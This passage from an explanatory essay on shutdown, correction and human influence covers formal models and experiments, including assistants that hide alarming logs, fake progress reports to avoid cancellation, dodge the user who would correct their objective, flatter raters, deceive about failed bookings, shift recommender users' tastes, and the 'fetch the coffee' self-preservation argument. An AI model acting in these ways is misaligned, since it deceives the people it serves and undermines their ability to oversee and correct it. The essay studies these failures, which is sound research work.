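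A message from the assistant can have the same effect. Take an assistant that gets a rare job of type X or Y 10% of the time each, and a routine job the other 80%. Its user is equally likely to be in any of four situations that only she can see:

| Her situation | Job X | Job Y | Routine job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | −100 | −1 |
| 2 | −100 | +50 | −1 |
| 3 | −100 | −100 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +100 | +100 | +12 |

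Without any messages, the best plan is to wait on every job. She can't tell the jobs apart, so she allows them only in situation 4, for an average of 7.4. Now let the assistant attach one of two labels to its requests. It uses them to tell X from Y, waits on those, and does routine jobs without asking, for an average of 9.8. It could keep waiting on everything by giving routine jobs the same label as Y, but that brings only 9.7. With a third label it goes back to waiting on every job and earns 10.2. One extra label has cut the share of jobs it waits on from 100% to 20%, and one more has restored it. (In the example that Garber and colleagues print, the shared label does exactly as well as acting alone, so the payoffs here differ slightly from theirs.)

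These policies maximize the human's payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that they may still be a concern because the payoff in such a model may not capture everything she cares about. For instance, she might value being in charge, which the payoffs in these tables don't include. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such games are common outside theory.

### A human who doesn't ask why the assistant is waiting

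In the File Deletion Game, the assistant waits only when the code is modern, so a user who knows its policy can infer from its waiting that the code is modern. Because people often miss such inferences, Garber and colleagues also model a human who decides from her own observations alone and infers nothing from the assistant's choice to wait. They cite experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps about each other. Another reason for this model is that finding the best joint policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in large games.

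For such a human, more information can make things worse (Proposition 6.3). In the paper's example, an action falls into one of three classes, which she can see, and one of two types, which the assistant can see:

| Class | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she sees the class, she allows class 1 and stops class 2, where the average is −1/2. The assistant's best response is to wait every time, and they earn (1 + 1) / 6 = 1/3. If she sees only whether the class is 3, she can't tell classes 1 and 2 apart, and she allows both because their combined average is 1/4. The assistant then waits with type A and shuts itself off with type B, and they earn (1 + 2) / 6 = 1/2. An assistant that could choose her display would choose the vaguer one to stop her from refusing the class 2, type A action.

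A user who understood the assistant's policy would not need the class hidden from her. Seeing class 2, she could reason that the assistant only ever proposes type A and allow it, for the same 1/2. So the assistant can avoid her mistaken refusal either by hiding the class or by explaining that it has already ruled out type B.

### An alarming log

The office assistant shows how an assistant can make this kind of choice wrongly. It has an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and it waits for the human's decision. It can show her a detailed log of its work. The log gives her what she needs to stop every bad action, but it is full of harmless warnings, and they alarm her into stopping 20% of the good ones. Showing it is worth

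0.6 × 10 × 0.8 = 4.8

If the assistant hides the log, she makes no such mistakes, but she lets a share x of the bad actions through:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 × x = 6 − 4x

The assistant gains by hiding the log if x is below 0.3. Suppose it believes x is 0.1. It expects 5.6 from hiding the log, so it hides it. If x is really 0.5, hiding the log is worth only 4, and she loses 0.8 because of a decision the assistant made for her benefit. The switch works throughout, and the assistant obeys every press.

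The assistant's uncertainty about x gives her little protection, because the expected payoff depends only on the average of x. Suppose the assistant thinks x is 0.1 with probability 0.7 and 0.7 with probability 0.3. The average is 0.28, so it hides the log, even though by its own estimate there is a 30% chance that she loses 1.6 as a result.

The assistant's later experience doesn't clearly reveal the error either. She stops 52% of actions when the log is displayed, and 20% when it is hidden and x is 0.5. If the assistant is sure that 40% of its actions are bad, it can infer that she is missing half of the bad ones. But if it is also unsure how good its actions are, the same 20% could mean that only 22% are bad and she catches nine out of ten of those. By reducing the number of presses, the assistant has removed evidence of its own mistakes.

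The assistant has a better option if it can explain the warnings. Suppose a note beside each harmless warning cuts her rate of mistaken stops from 20% to 5%, and she still catches every bad action. Showing the annotated log is then worth 5.7, which is better than hiding it unless x is below 0.075.

### Definitions that rule out such influence

Carey and Everitt define what it takes for a human to stay in control of shutdown. In their model, the AI system first does something that may influence the human, who then makes a request H, and the system decides how to respond. H = 0 is a request to shut down. S = 0 means that the system has shut down, along with any other agents it has created. U is the value of the outcome to the human, with 0 as neutral.

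A system is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The expression do(H = 0) means that somebody sets the request to "shut down" regardless of what she would have said, as in a test press. An assistant that hides the log but responds to every press is still obedient. Obedience rules out disabling the switch but permits any influence on whether she uses it.

Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition on the human, which they call vigilance. She is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever

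E[U | what she sees] < E[U if it shuts down | what she sees]

She may ask for shutdown more often than this. The expectations are calculated under the system's actual policy, so she has to judge correctly what her evidence implies, given how the system behaves.

An obedient system can still harm a vigilant human by making itself indispensable. If letting it continue is worth −10 to her and shutting it down would now be worth −50, she doesn't ask for shutdown. Carey and Everitt address this by also requiring caution, which means that the expected value of shutting the system down is at least 0. A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, cautious, and certain to keep her vigilant. Any such policy has an expected value of at least 0 for her, because she asks for shutdown and gets it when continuing looks worse than stopping. When she lets the system continue, that is at least as good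 as shutdown, which does her no harm on average.

Non-obstruction, an idea Carey and Everitt take from Alexander Turner, concerns what would happen if the human changed her mind. Given a list of other things she might want and how she would behave if she wanted them, a policy is non-obstructive if, in each case, it serves her at least as well as shutting down would. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and keeps her vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive for every such change that leaves her vigilant. This result does not involve caution, so a non-obstructive system may still make itself indispensable.

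The definitions sort the ways of avoiding a press like this:

| What the assistant does | Obedience | Non-obstruction, for changes that leave her vigilant | Shutdown instructability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the switch | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Distracts her, so that she overlooks evidence on her screen | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Hides only the logs that would make her stop it, and she thinks nothing of a missing log | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
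| Hides every log | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Makes its own shutdown harmful to her | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |

The two kinds of hiding differ because a human's vigilance is defined relative to what she can see. If the assistant hides only the logs that would make her stop it, a missing log is a very bad sign. The hidden logs belong to the 40% of actions that are bad and to another 12% that are good, so an action without a log is worth about −5.4 on average, and a vigilant human would stop it.

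If the assistant hides every log, a missing log gives her no evidence about the action. Suppose some other warning light still flags half of the bad actions, so x is 0.5. When the light stays dark, the action is good with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and is worth 5 on average, so she is right to let it through on her evidence. She is vigilant, the assistant is obedient, and shutting it down does no harm, so the assistant meets the definition of shutdown instructability, even though hiding the log leaves her with 4 on average instead of 4.8. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't withhold information to avoid shutdown. That is true when the system hides logs selectively and the human draws no conclusion from a missing one, but their formal condition doesn't rule out a policy of never showing her the log.

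Non-obstruction misses this case because it compares the assistant with one that has shut down, not with one that has kept her informed. Suppose a bad action becomes worth −100 to her. Without a log, an action that the light doesn't flag is worth −17.5 on average, so a vigilant human stops everything and ends up with 0. This is no worse than shutdown, so the assistant counts as non-obstructive, even though she would have had 4.8 with the log. Hiding the log does count as obstructive if the list includes a human whose stakes rise but who still trusts the warning light, because she ends up with 6 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = −14. But she is no longer vigilant, so the theorem doesn't cover her.

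Carey and Everitt acknowledge that shutdown instructability also allows manipulation on other matters. A system could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. As long as the benefits outweigh the harm, a vigilant human has no reason to shut it down. Their definition concerns what a system does, not what it intends, which makes it easier to test.

### Shutting down without keeping her informed

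Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever the user's evidence favours it, whether or not she asks. One example is a chatbot that manipulates a user into requesting the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she requests. It shuts down when it should, but only because it has worked out her wishes and reversed her answer. If she cared only about being obeyed, the chatbot's behaviour would be worth −1 to her, whereas shutting down would have been worth 0.

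A sufficiently uncertain system can't rely on this trick. Suppose a shutdown-aligned system is cautious, controls whether it shuts down, and doesn't shut down every time. Suppose also that, whatever it observes, it can never rule out that shutdown is the better choice when the human has asked for it or is no longer vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system must keep her vigilant and obey her shutdown requests. It can't work out the right decision without her, so it needs her to decide well. This is a rigorous version of the hope that uncertainty makes a value learner defer, but the condition is demanding, because a single observation that ruled out shutdown as the better choice in such a case would break it.

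An assistant in an assistance game can fail that condition by being confident about how people react. In another example from the paper, the operator wants one of three options, each with probability 1/3. Manipulation changes which option she names, and the game slightly rewards it. An assistant that is confident it knows how her answer will change manipulates her and then corrects for the change, expecting this to be worth more than 2/3. If she instead reacts according to the model it considered less likely, the plan is worth −2/3. Leaving her alone and doing what she says is worth 2/3 under both models.

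Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that produces a shutdown-instructable policy whenever one exists. The system pursues whatever goal it has, but only through policies that satisfy the three conditions. But vigilance and caution both depend on U, her true utility, and designers who knew U could have the system maximize it. They suggest approximating vigilance without knowing U, such as by training systems to explain the consequences of their plans, having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her, or using tools that inspect a model's internals to detect lies. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because their theorem requires her to be vigilant with probability one.

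## What trained systems have done to the people who rate them

The theory so far concerns agents that consider several hypotheses about what a person wants and revise them when she speaks, makes a choice or reaches for the off switch. Developers who train a chatbot on ratings or a recommender on clicks instead adjust the system until the ratings or clicks go up. The system has no such hypotheses to revise, and the ratings or clicks are its goal rather than evidence about some further goal.

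A system trained only on ratings is the extreme case of the assistant that earned extra points whenever the human said yes. Those points are its only reward, so it chooses the leading question over the neutral one.

Experiments on such systems can therefore show that training on a human signal leads to influence over that signal, but not that a value learner with a correct human model would do the same. These systems are closer to a value learner that predicts people's reactions well but takes each reaction at face value, since that learner also prefers the leading question.

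### Users who reward the wrong reply

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They used a training method called KTO to make replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. They repeated the cycle of rating and training until the ratings stopped improving.

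In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. This is close to the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues derived for raters who see only part of what an AI does. Sometimes the chatbot suggested that the trip was a bad idea, which avoids the bad rating by changing what the user asks for.

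In the other settings, the trained model encouraged a harmful habit when users wanted it to, left out the drawbacks when users were undecided about trying something harmful, and agreed with users' political opinions, even extreme ones. With the undecided users, it gained by changing what they did as well as what they thought of its reply. The simulation made the harmful choice turn out pleasantly, so users who made that choice gave better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this part of the set-up unrealistic. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and it also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

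Most people who ask for help with a harmful habit would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so researchers ran a version of the experiment in which only some users did. Even when those users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

The rarity of susceptible users does little to protect them. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% approve only of honest advice. A model that treats everyone alike gets the most approval, 98%, by being honest. A model that can tell the two groups apart can get 100%. If it misjudges each user with probability e, its approval is 1 − e, so treating people differently improves its ratings only if e is below 2%. In the experiment the groups were easy to tell apart, because the text introducing a susceptible user described someone gullible or dependent on the chatbot.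 The behaviour still appeared when the text didn't mention gullibility. Real users may give weaker cues, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has more cues to use.

Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Filtering out conversations that looked harmful worked in some settings but left subtler influence in others.

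The team also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified the harmful replies as good for the user, although training had never rewarded its reasoning. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a small minority of real users who rate in this way would be enough to produce the behaviour. It is also unclear whether longer planning makes the influence worse. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable, and the resulting behaviour was no more harmful than with one or two steps.

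### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began rolling it back three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

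One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others affected how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. We therefore can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed on their own.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. The user trial measured ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, which are much the same signals that the new training rewarded. If people rate flattery highly, flattery raises the score both in training and in the trial meant to catch it.

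The company also wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage that users reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A value learner could make the same mistake if its model of humans treated a rating given a minute after a reply as the person's settled opinion of that reply.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training on ratings can increase sycophancy although no step of it aims at sycophancy. They treat training as a reweighting of the replies that the model could already give. If the starting model gives reply y with probability P₀(y), and the learned reward function scores that reply r(y), the trained model gives it with probability

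P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(k × r(y)) / Z

Here k measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees with her 30% of the time. If agreeing scores 1 and correcting her scores 0, the trained model agrees 54% of the time at k = 1 and 76% at k = 2, where k is how strongly training favours higher scores. If the scores are reversed, agreement falls to 14% at k = 1. Training shifts the model toward whatever raters favoured, and a larger k shifts it further. The calculation doesn't assume that the system makes plans or models the user.

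A developer who compares only average scores can wrongly predict whether training will increase agreement. Suppose that corrections all score 0, that nine in ten agreeing replies score −0.5, and that the tenth is especially charming and scores 3. Agreement now has the lower average score, −0.15. At k = 0.1, training reduces agreement very slightly, to 29.8%. At k = 1, the charming replies outweigh the others and agreement rises to 52%.

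Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken opinion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which are trained to predict people's ratings. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then generated several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On the prompts where agreement had scored higher, generating more replies made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user. On the rest, it made agreement less likely, so the answers to most prompts became more truthful.

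The experiment doesn't show why raters prefer agreement. They may like a supportive tone, or they may share the user's mistake. If they share it, users who rate replies to their own questions should reward agreement more than independent raters would. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. If they are right, thumbs-up data from users would be a worse signal than the judgements of paid raters. Williams and colleagues give a separate reason to expect user ratings to be worse. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

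Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. The penalty is 1 point in the first example above and about 0.94 at k = 1 in the example with the charming replies. They have not tested the penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a detector that recognises even implied agreement, and training may then teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

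A value learner with a correct model of humans would not need the penalty, because it would already give little weight to approval gained by agreeing with the rater.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

Besides telling people what they like to hear (sycophancy), a model can raise its ratings by making wrong answers look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar answers and one from general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs in a hurry tend to write only a few simple tests.

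The team then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Training barely improved the share of correct answers, but people approved of more of them:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
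|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The judges spent at least as long on the later answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. After training, the model's wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

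This was the best evidence that ordinary training on ratings leads a model to mislead real people, but it is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models never saw the text that the questions were about, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right. The model being trained saw the text, but the code had cut it so short that another language model judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

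Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the version with general preferences, using the full texts, a newer model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed around 50%. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they again hid the texts from the reward model and shortened them for the trained model, but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, while the older model or the lack of written-out reasoning may explain part of the original fall in accuracy. They did not repeat the human study, the other version of the question task, or the programming task, where the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

 

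According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human judges often lack the full text too. Many real judges do lack it, but the original paper did not give this reason, and developers would normally avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these models. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a model can often raise its reward by being right. If a task is too hard for the rater to check and for the model to solve, sounding right may again be the only way to raise the reward.

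The dispute also weakens the case for the simulated-user experiments, because Williams and colleagues had cited this study as supporting evidence from real people. Chandna and colleagues accept that an incentive to mislead exists and that training on users' own ratings has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems. They question how strongly it appears when paid raters provide the feedback.

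### Recommenders and changing tastes

In all these cases, the system gets a better rating from a person whose preferences stay roughly the same. A recommender can also gain by changing a user's tastes, as the theory of changing preferences predicts. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated users, whose preferences the researchers could read directly.

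One study modeled each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with engagement increasing the more closely an item matched that taste. At each of ten steps, the recommender chose a mix of content and the user picked an item. The user's taste then drifted towards tastes they expected to be easy to satisfy, given the content they had been seeing. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from people whose tastes lay there.

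The team compared a recommender that maximizes engagement at the next step with one that plans for the long term. They scored both by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random content:

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
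| Long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long term, rewarded for all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender earned the most engagement by moving users towards one region of the circle, and the content it showed them had no value by their original tastes. The next-step recommender moved them the same way but less far, so a short horizon reduced the influence without removing it. Rewarding the long-term recommender for all three scores largely prevented the shift. Engagement fell by about 30% as a result, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

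A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model overestimated the unrestricted long-term recommender's total across the three scores, predicting 8.91 when the true total was 6.33, but it still ranked the restricted version higher. The inference depends on an assumed link between tastes and choices, which is the same kind of human model that a value learner needs.

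Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive to change people's tastes, and they note that real settings may differ. Their result shows that ordinary training can find this strategy when it is worthwhile. By their account, as of 2022 nobody had measured how often it is worthwhile on a real platform.

### How persuasive current models are

An incentive to influence people matters more if the system is good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The table gives the shift in percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated:

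| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

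Much of the AI's lead came from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It was still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary online worker, so short messages alone would not make an assistant's requests for approval harmless.

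In these experiments on political opinions and donations, the researchers told the AI to persuade. The experiments are evidence of what a model can do when asked, not of whether training on ratings would lead it to persuade its raters. The 2025 update to ChatGPT is better evidence on that point, though it concerns flattery rather than argument.

### An assistant that keeps its uncertainty

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant comes much closer to the theory than any of these systems. A single neural network, trained on a simulated builder, estimates the probability of each type of block at each position in the house the person wants, revises those estimates as she builds, and predicts her next moves. The assistant plans ahead using both the predicted house and the predicted moves. The two predictions aren't guaranteed to agree, but neither is a fixed rule that would lag behind as the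 other improved.

This assistant has few ways to influence the builder in the game. She sees the finished house as a transparent outline, so her goal can't change, and she sees the blocks, so the assistant can't easily hide anything. It could still place a block it is unsure about to see whether she breaks it, which would give it information but take up her time. The study did not test for such influence, so it can't confirm or refute the theory's predictions.

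It does contain one indirect check on whether an assistant rewarded only for its own moves might keep the human from acting. In simulation, the human made about 200 moves alongside such an assistant, the same as when she built alone. This is weak reassurance, because that assistant built only 3.5% of the house and may have done too little to obstruct her. The full assistant, which shares the human's reward, cut her moves to 158 and raised the finished share of the house from 71% to 80%. An obstructive assistant would also have reduced her moves, but more of the house would not have been finished.

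Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which knows the task, would judge at the end whether it was done. Fooling the simulated user would then not increase the chatbot's reward. The chatbot could still influence the judge, though. In the experiments with simulated ratings, language models that screened conversations recognised open encouragement of harmful habits but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the judge with hidden tests, which leave less room for persuasion but work only for tasks that a test can check.

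## Agents that pursue the human's current instructions

An assistant might have less to gain from influencing people if it never tried to work out what they value. It would follow the human's current instruction, and she could correct it by giving a new one. Whether this removes the incentive to influence her depends on how the assistant plans for changes in her instructions.

### Judging the future by the present objective

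Everitt and colleagues analyse agents whose reward function can change while they run. Write S_t for the state of the world at step t and Θ_t for the reward function in force at that step. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent chooses its actions to maximize

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)

over the remaining steps. It can raise this sum by bringing about better states, or by bringing about a more generous Θ. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that can rewrite their own code, proposed a repair. The agent scores every future step by the reward function it has at step k, when it makes its choice:

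Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

The agent's actions at step k cannot alter Θ_k, and switching later to a reward function that gives higher rewards no longer increases the sum. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. An assistant of this kind that is told to clear an archive judges all its plans by how well they clear it. If the human tells it tomorrow to restore the archive, it will then judge its plans by how well they restore it.

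Such an agent can undo its own work. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, it may push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Decision theorists call this time-inconsistency. An agent can handle it in two ways, which lead to opposite attitudes to correction.

### Planning for the change or ignoring it

In the gridworld, each rock or diamond in the goal area earns the agent +1 or −1 per step. One parameter sets the reward for rocks and another sets it for diamonds. Both start with the wrong sign, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Passing the user corrects them, and stepping on a parameter's tile flips its sign.

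Suppose the agent has ten steps left. The direct route to a rock passes the user and would let the agent have a rock in the goal area for the last six steps. A detour around her would reduce that to four. If she corrects the agent, it will deliver a diamond instead.

An agent that plans for the change in its objective predicts that it will end up fetching a diamond if it takes the direct route. Its current objective assigns −6 to a diamond in the goal area for six steps and 4 to the detour, so it goes around the user. An agent that ignores the change plans as if it would keep fetching rocks on either route. It values the direct route at 6 and the detour at 4, so it walks past the user, who corrects it, and it then fetches a diamond.

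Everitt and colleagues prove under three assumptions that the agent that plans for changes can have only one instrumental goal for its reward function, which is to preserve it (Claim 2). They need only two of those assumptions to prove that the agent that ignores changes has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function (Claim 3). The idea of ignoring changes comes from work by Orseau and Armstrong (2016) on agents that people can safely interrupt.

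Here is how the agents compare if the world holds one diamond and two rocks and each agent gets everything it wants into the goal area:

| Agent | What it does | Reward per step by its own final objective | Reward per step by the user's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Makes both objects valuable and collects both | 3 | −1 |
| Present objective, plans for changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
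| Present objective, ignores changes | Passes the user, leaves the tiles alone, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learner | Goes to the user as soon as possible, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that plans for changes does worst for the user. It leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering because it prevents her from correcting the objective. The last two agents both meet the user, but for different reasons. The direct learner seeks her out to learn what she wants. The agent that ignores changes meets her only because she is on its way. If she stood one square to the side, it would have no reason to take the extra step and would go on collecting rocks.

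Designers may not always get to choose whether an agent ignores changes or plans for them. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that this depends partly on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, which values an action as if the agent will always take the next action it currently estimates to be best, may naturally ignore changes. Some variants of SARSA, a close relative that learns from the next action the agent actually takes, may naturally plan for them.

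### What the claim about ignoring changes covers

Claim 3 assumes that the reward function, like the direct learner's data, is private to the agent. That assumption fails if other people can see the reward function and respond to it. An agent might then change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

The claim also assumes that the reward function scores states of the world, not later reward functions. People's instructions often break this assumption. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, which is an instruction about her later instructions. If the assistant takes this to mean that she should stop wanting fast food, it has a reason to influence what she asks for next, even if it ignores changes to its own objective.

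The claim covers only the agent's influence on its own objective, and a person can matter to a plan in other ways. If the instruction is to get a person's signature on a contract, the assistant gains by persuading her to sign. If it needs her permission to delete a file, it still gains by asking when she is tired. Unplugging the assistant changes the state of the world, so an agent that ignores changes to its objective may still plan to avoid being unplugged. The claim covers a shutdown command only if the command works by replacing the objective.

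### Two readings of "do what you are told"

"Follow instructions" can mean that the assistant should fulfil as many of the human's instructions as it can over time, or that it should carry out the one she has already given it. These two goals give the assistant opposite incentives for how it treats her next instruction.

Suppose she gives the assistant one instruction a day. If it doesn't influence her, she asks for hard things, and it succeeds at 60% of them. It could instead spend the first day botching a hard task so badly that she asks only for easy things afterwards, at which it always succeeds. Over ten days, it fulfils an average of 6 instructions if it leaves her alone and 9 if it discourages her first. Even over three days, discouraging her gives a higher average, 2 instead of 1.8. From the second day on, the assistant is perfectly obedient. It is scored by the same real-time reward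 that made converting Bob worthwhile, except that the reward counts fulfilled instructions instead of satisfaction. An assistant that counts instructions would also gain by getting her to split one request into ten.

An assistant that only carries out the present instruction gains nothing from making the next one easy, because it won't evaluate its actions by the next one. But it may still gain by preventing the next instruction. Suppose it is working on a task worth 10 when finished. The human receives an automatic progress report every night, and tonight's report would lead her to cancel the task with probability 0.5. Faking the report would take time worth 1.

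- If the assistant plans for a change of instruction, the honest report is worth 5 and the fake one 9, so it fakes the report.
- If it ignores such changes, the honest report is worth 10 and the fake one 9, so it leaves the report alone.

Now suppose that the reports aren't automatic and that writing one takes time worth 1. The assistant that ignores changes doesn't write any unless her instruction includes them. It has no incentive to inform her or to hide information from her.

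### Learning what she means

Some researchers think developers should first aim for AI that follows instructions. Seth Herd (2024) argues for this in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that has its own goals and keeps learning. His proposed system learns what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than what they want, and its goal is to do what they mean. He compares it to a good employee who is sure the boss would love a holiday but still doesn't clear the boss's calendar without asking.

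This restraint can prevent unwanted influence. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a man who wishes on Monday that on Tuesday he would want to exercise, but doesn't trust an AI to bring this about. An assistant that served his wishes might manipulate him into wanting to exercise, while one that followed his instructions would leave him alone until he asked. Such a rule can also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, if Diana asked her trainer for nudges and Bob never asked for conspiracy theories.

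An assistant that has to work out what someone meant by an instruction is still a learner, and it can still gain by influencing the answer. Suppose "tidy the archive" is equally likely to mean relabelling the boxes, which the assistant can always do, or checking every file, which it manages 40% of the time. Success is worth 10. If the assistant asks an honest question, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A leading question ("You just want the boxes relabelled, don't you?") always gets a yes. If the assistant takes that yes at face value, it expects 10 and prefers the leading question. If it knows that the yes is uninformative, it expects only 5, from relabelling the boxes, and prefers the honest question. So it needs a correct model of the human for the same reason a value learner does, though only for the narrower question of what the instruction meant.

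Readers pressed Herd on this point in comments on his later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025). One argued that perfect instruction-following may amount to sharing the person's values, because people want a system that does what they mean. One example in the exchange was that a system told to fetch coffee might, if it took a lot of initiative, reshape the person's life so that they sleep better and no longer want the coffee. Herd accepted that perfectly understanding instructions would require perfectly understanding values, but replied that instruction-following tolerates more mistakes, because the person can keep clarifying what they mean and the system can keep asking.

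### The coffee problem returns

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on assistance games and the off switch, summed up the argument for self-preservation as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line quoted in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025). Herd's 2025 post extends the argument to instructions, which gives Claim 2 in ordinary language. A capable assistant whose top priority is to bring the coffee has a reason to stop anyone from changing that priority, so training a system to fulfil the last instruction it received undermines the correctability that made instruction-following attractive.

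Herd's remedy is to make the system care about the next instruction as well. In 2024 he had already asked for a goal that covers what its humans say now, have said, and will say. He had also noticed that a system maximizing that goal might seize as much power as possible so that it could carry out future commands, or manipulate its user into situations it preferred even if she had told it not to pursue them directly. He answered then that AI will probably improve slowly enough for people to question the system, correct it and shut it down before it can manipulate them.

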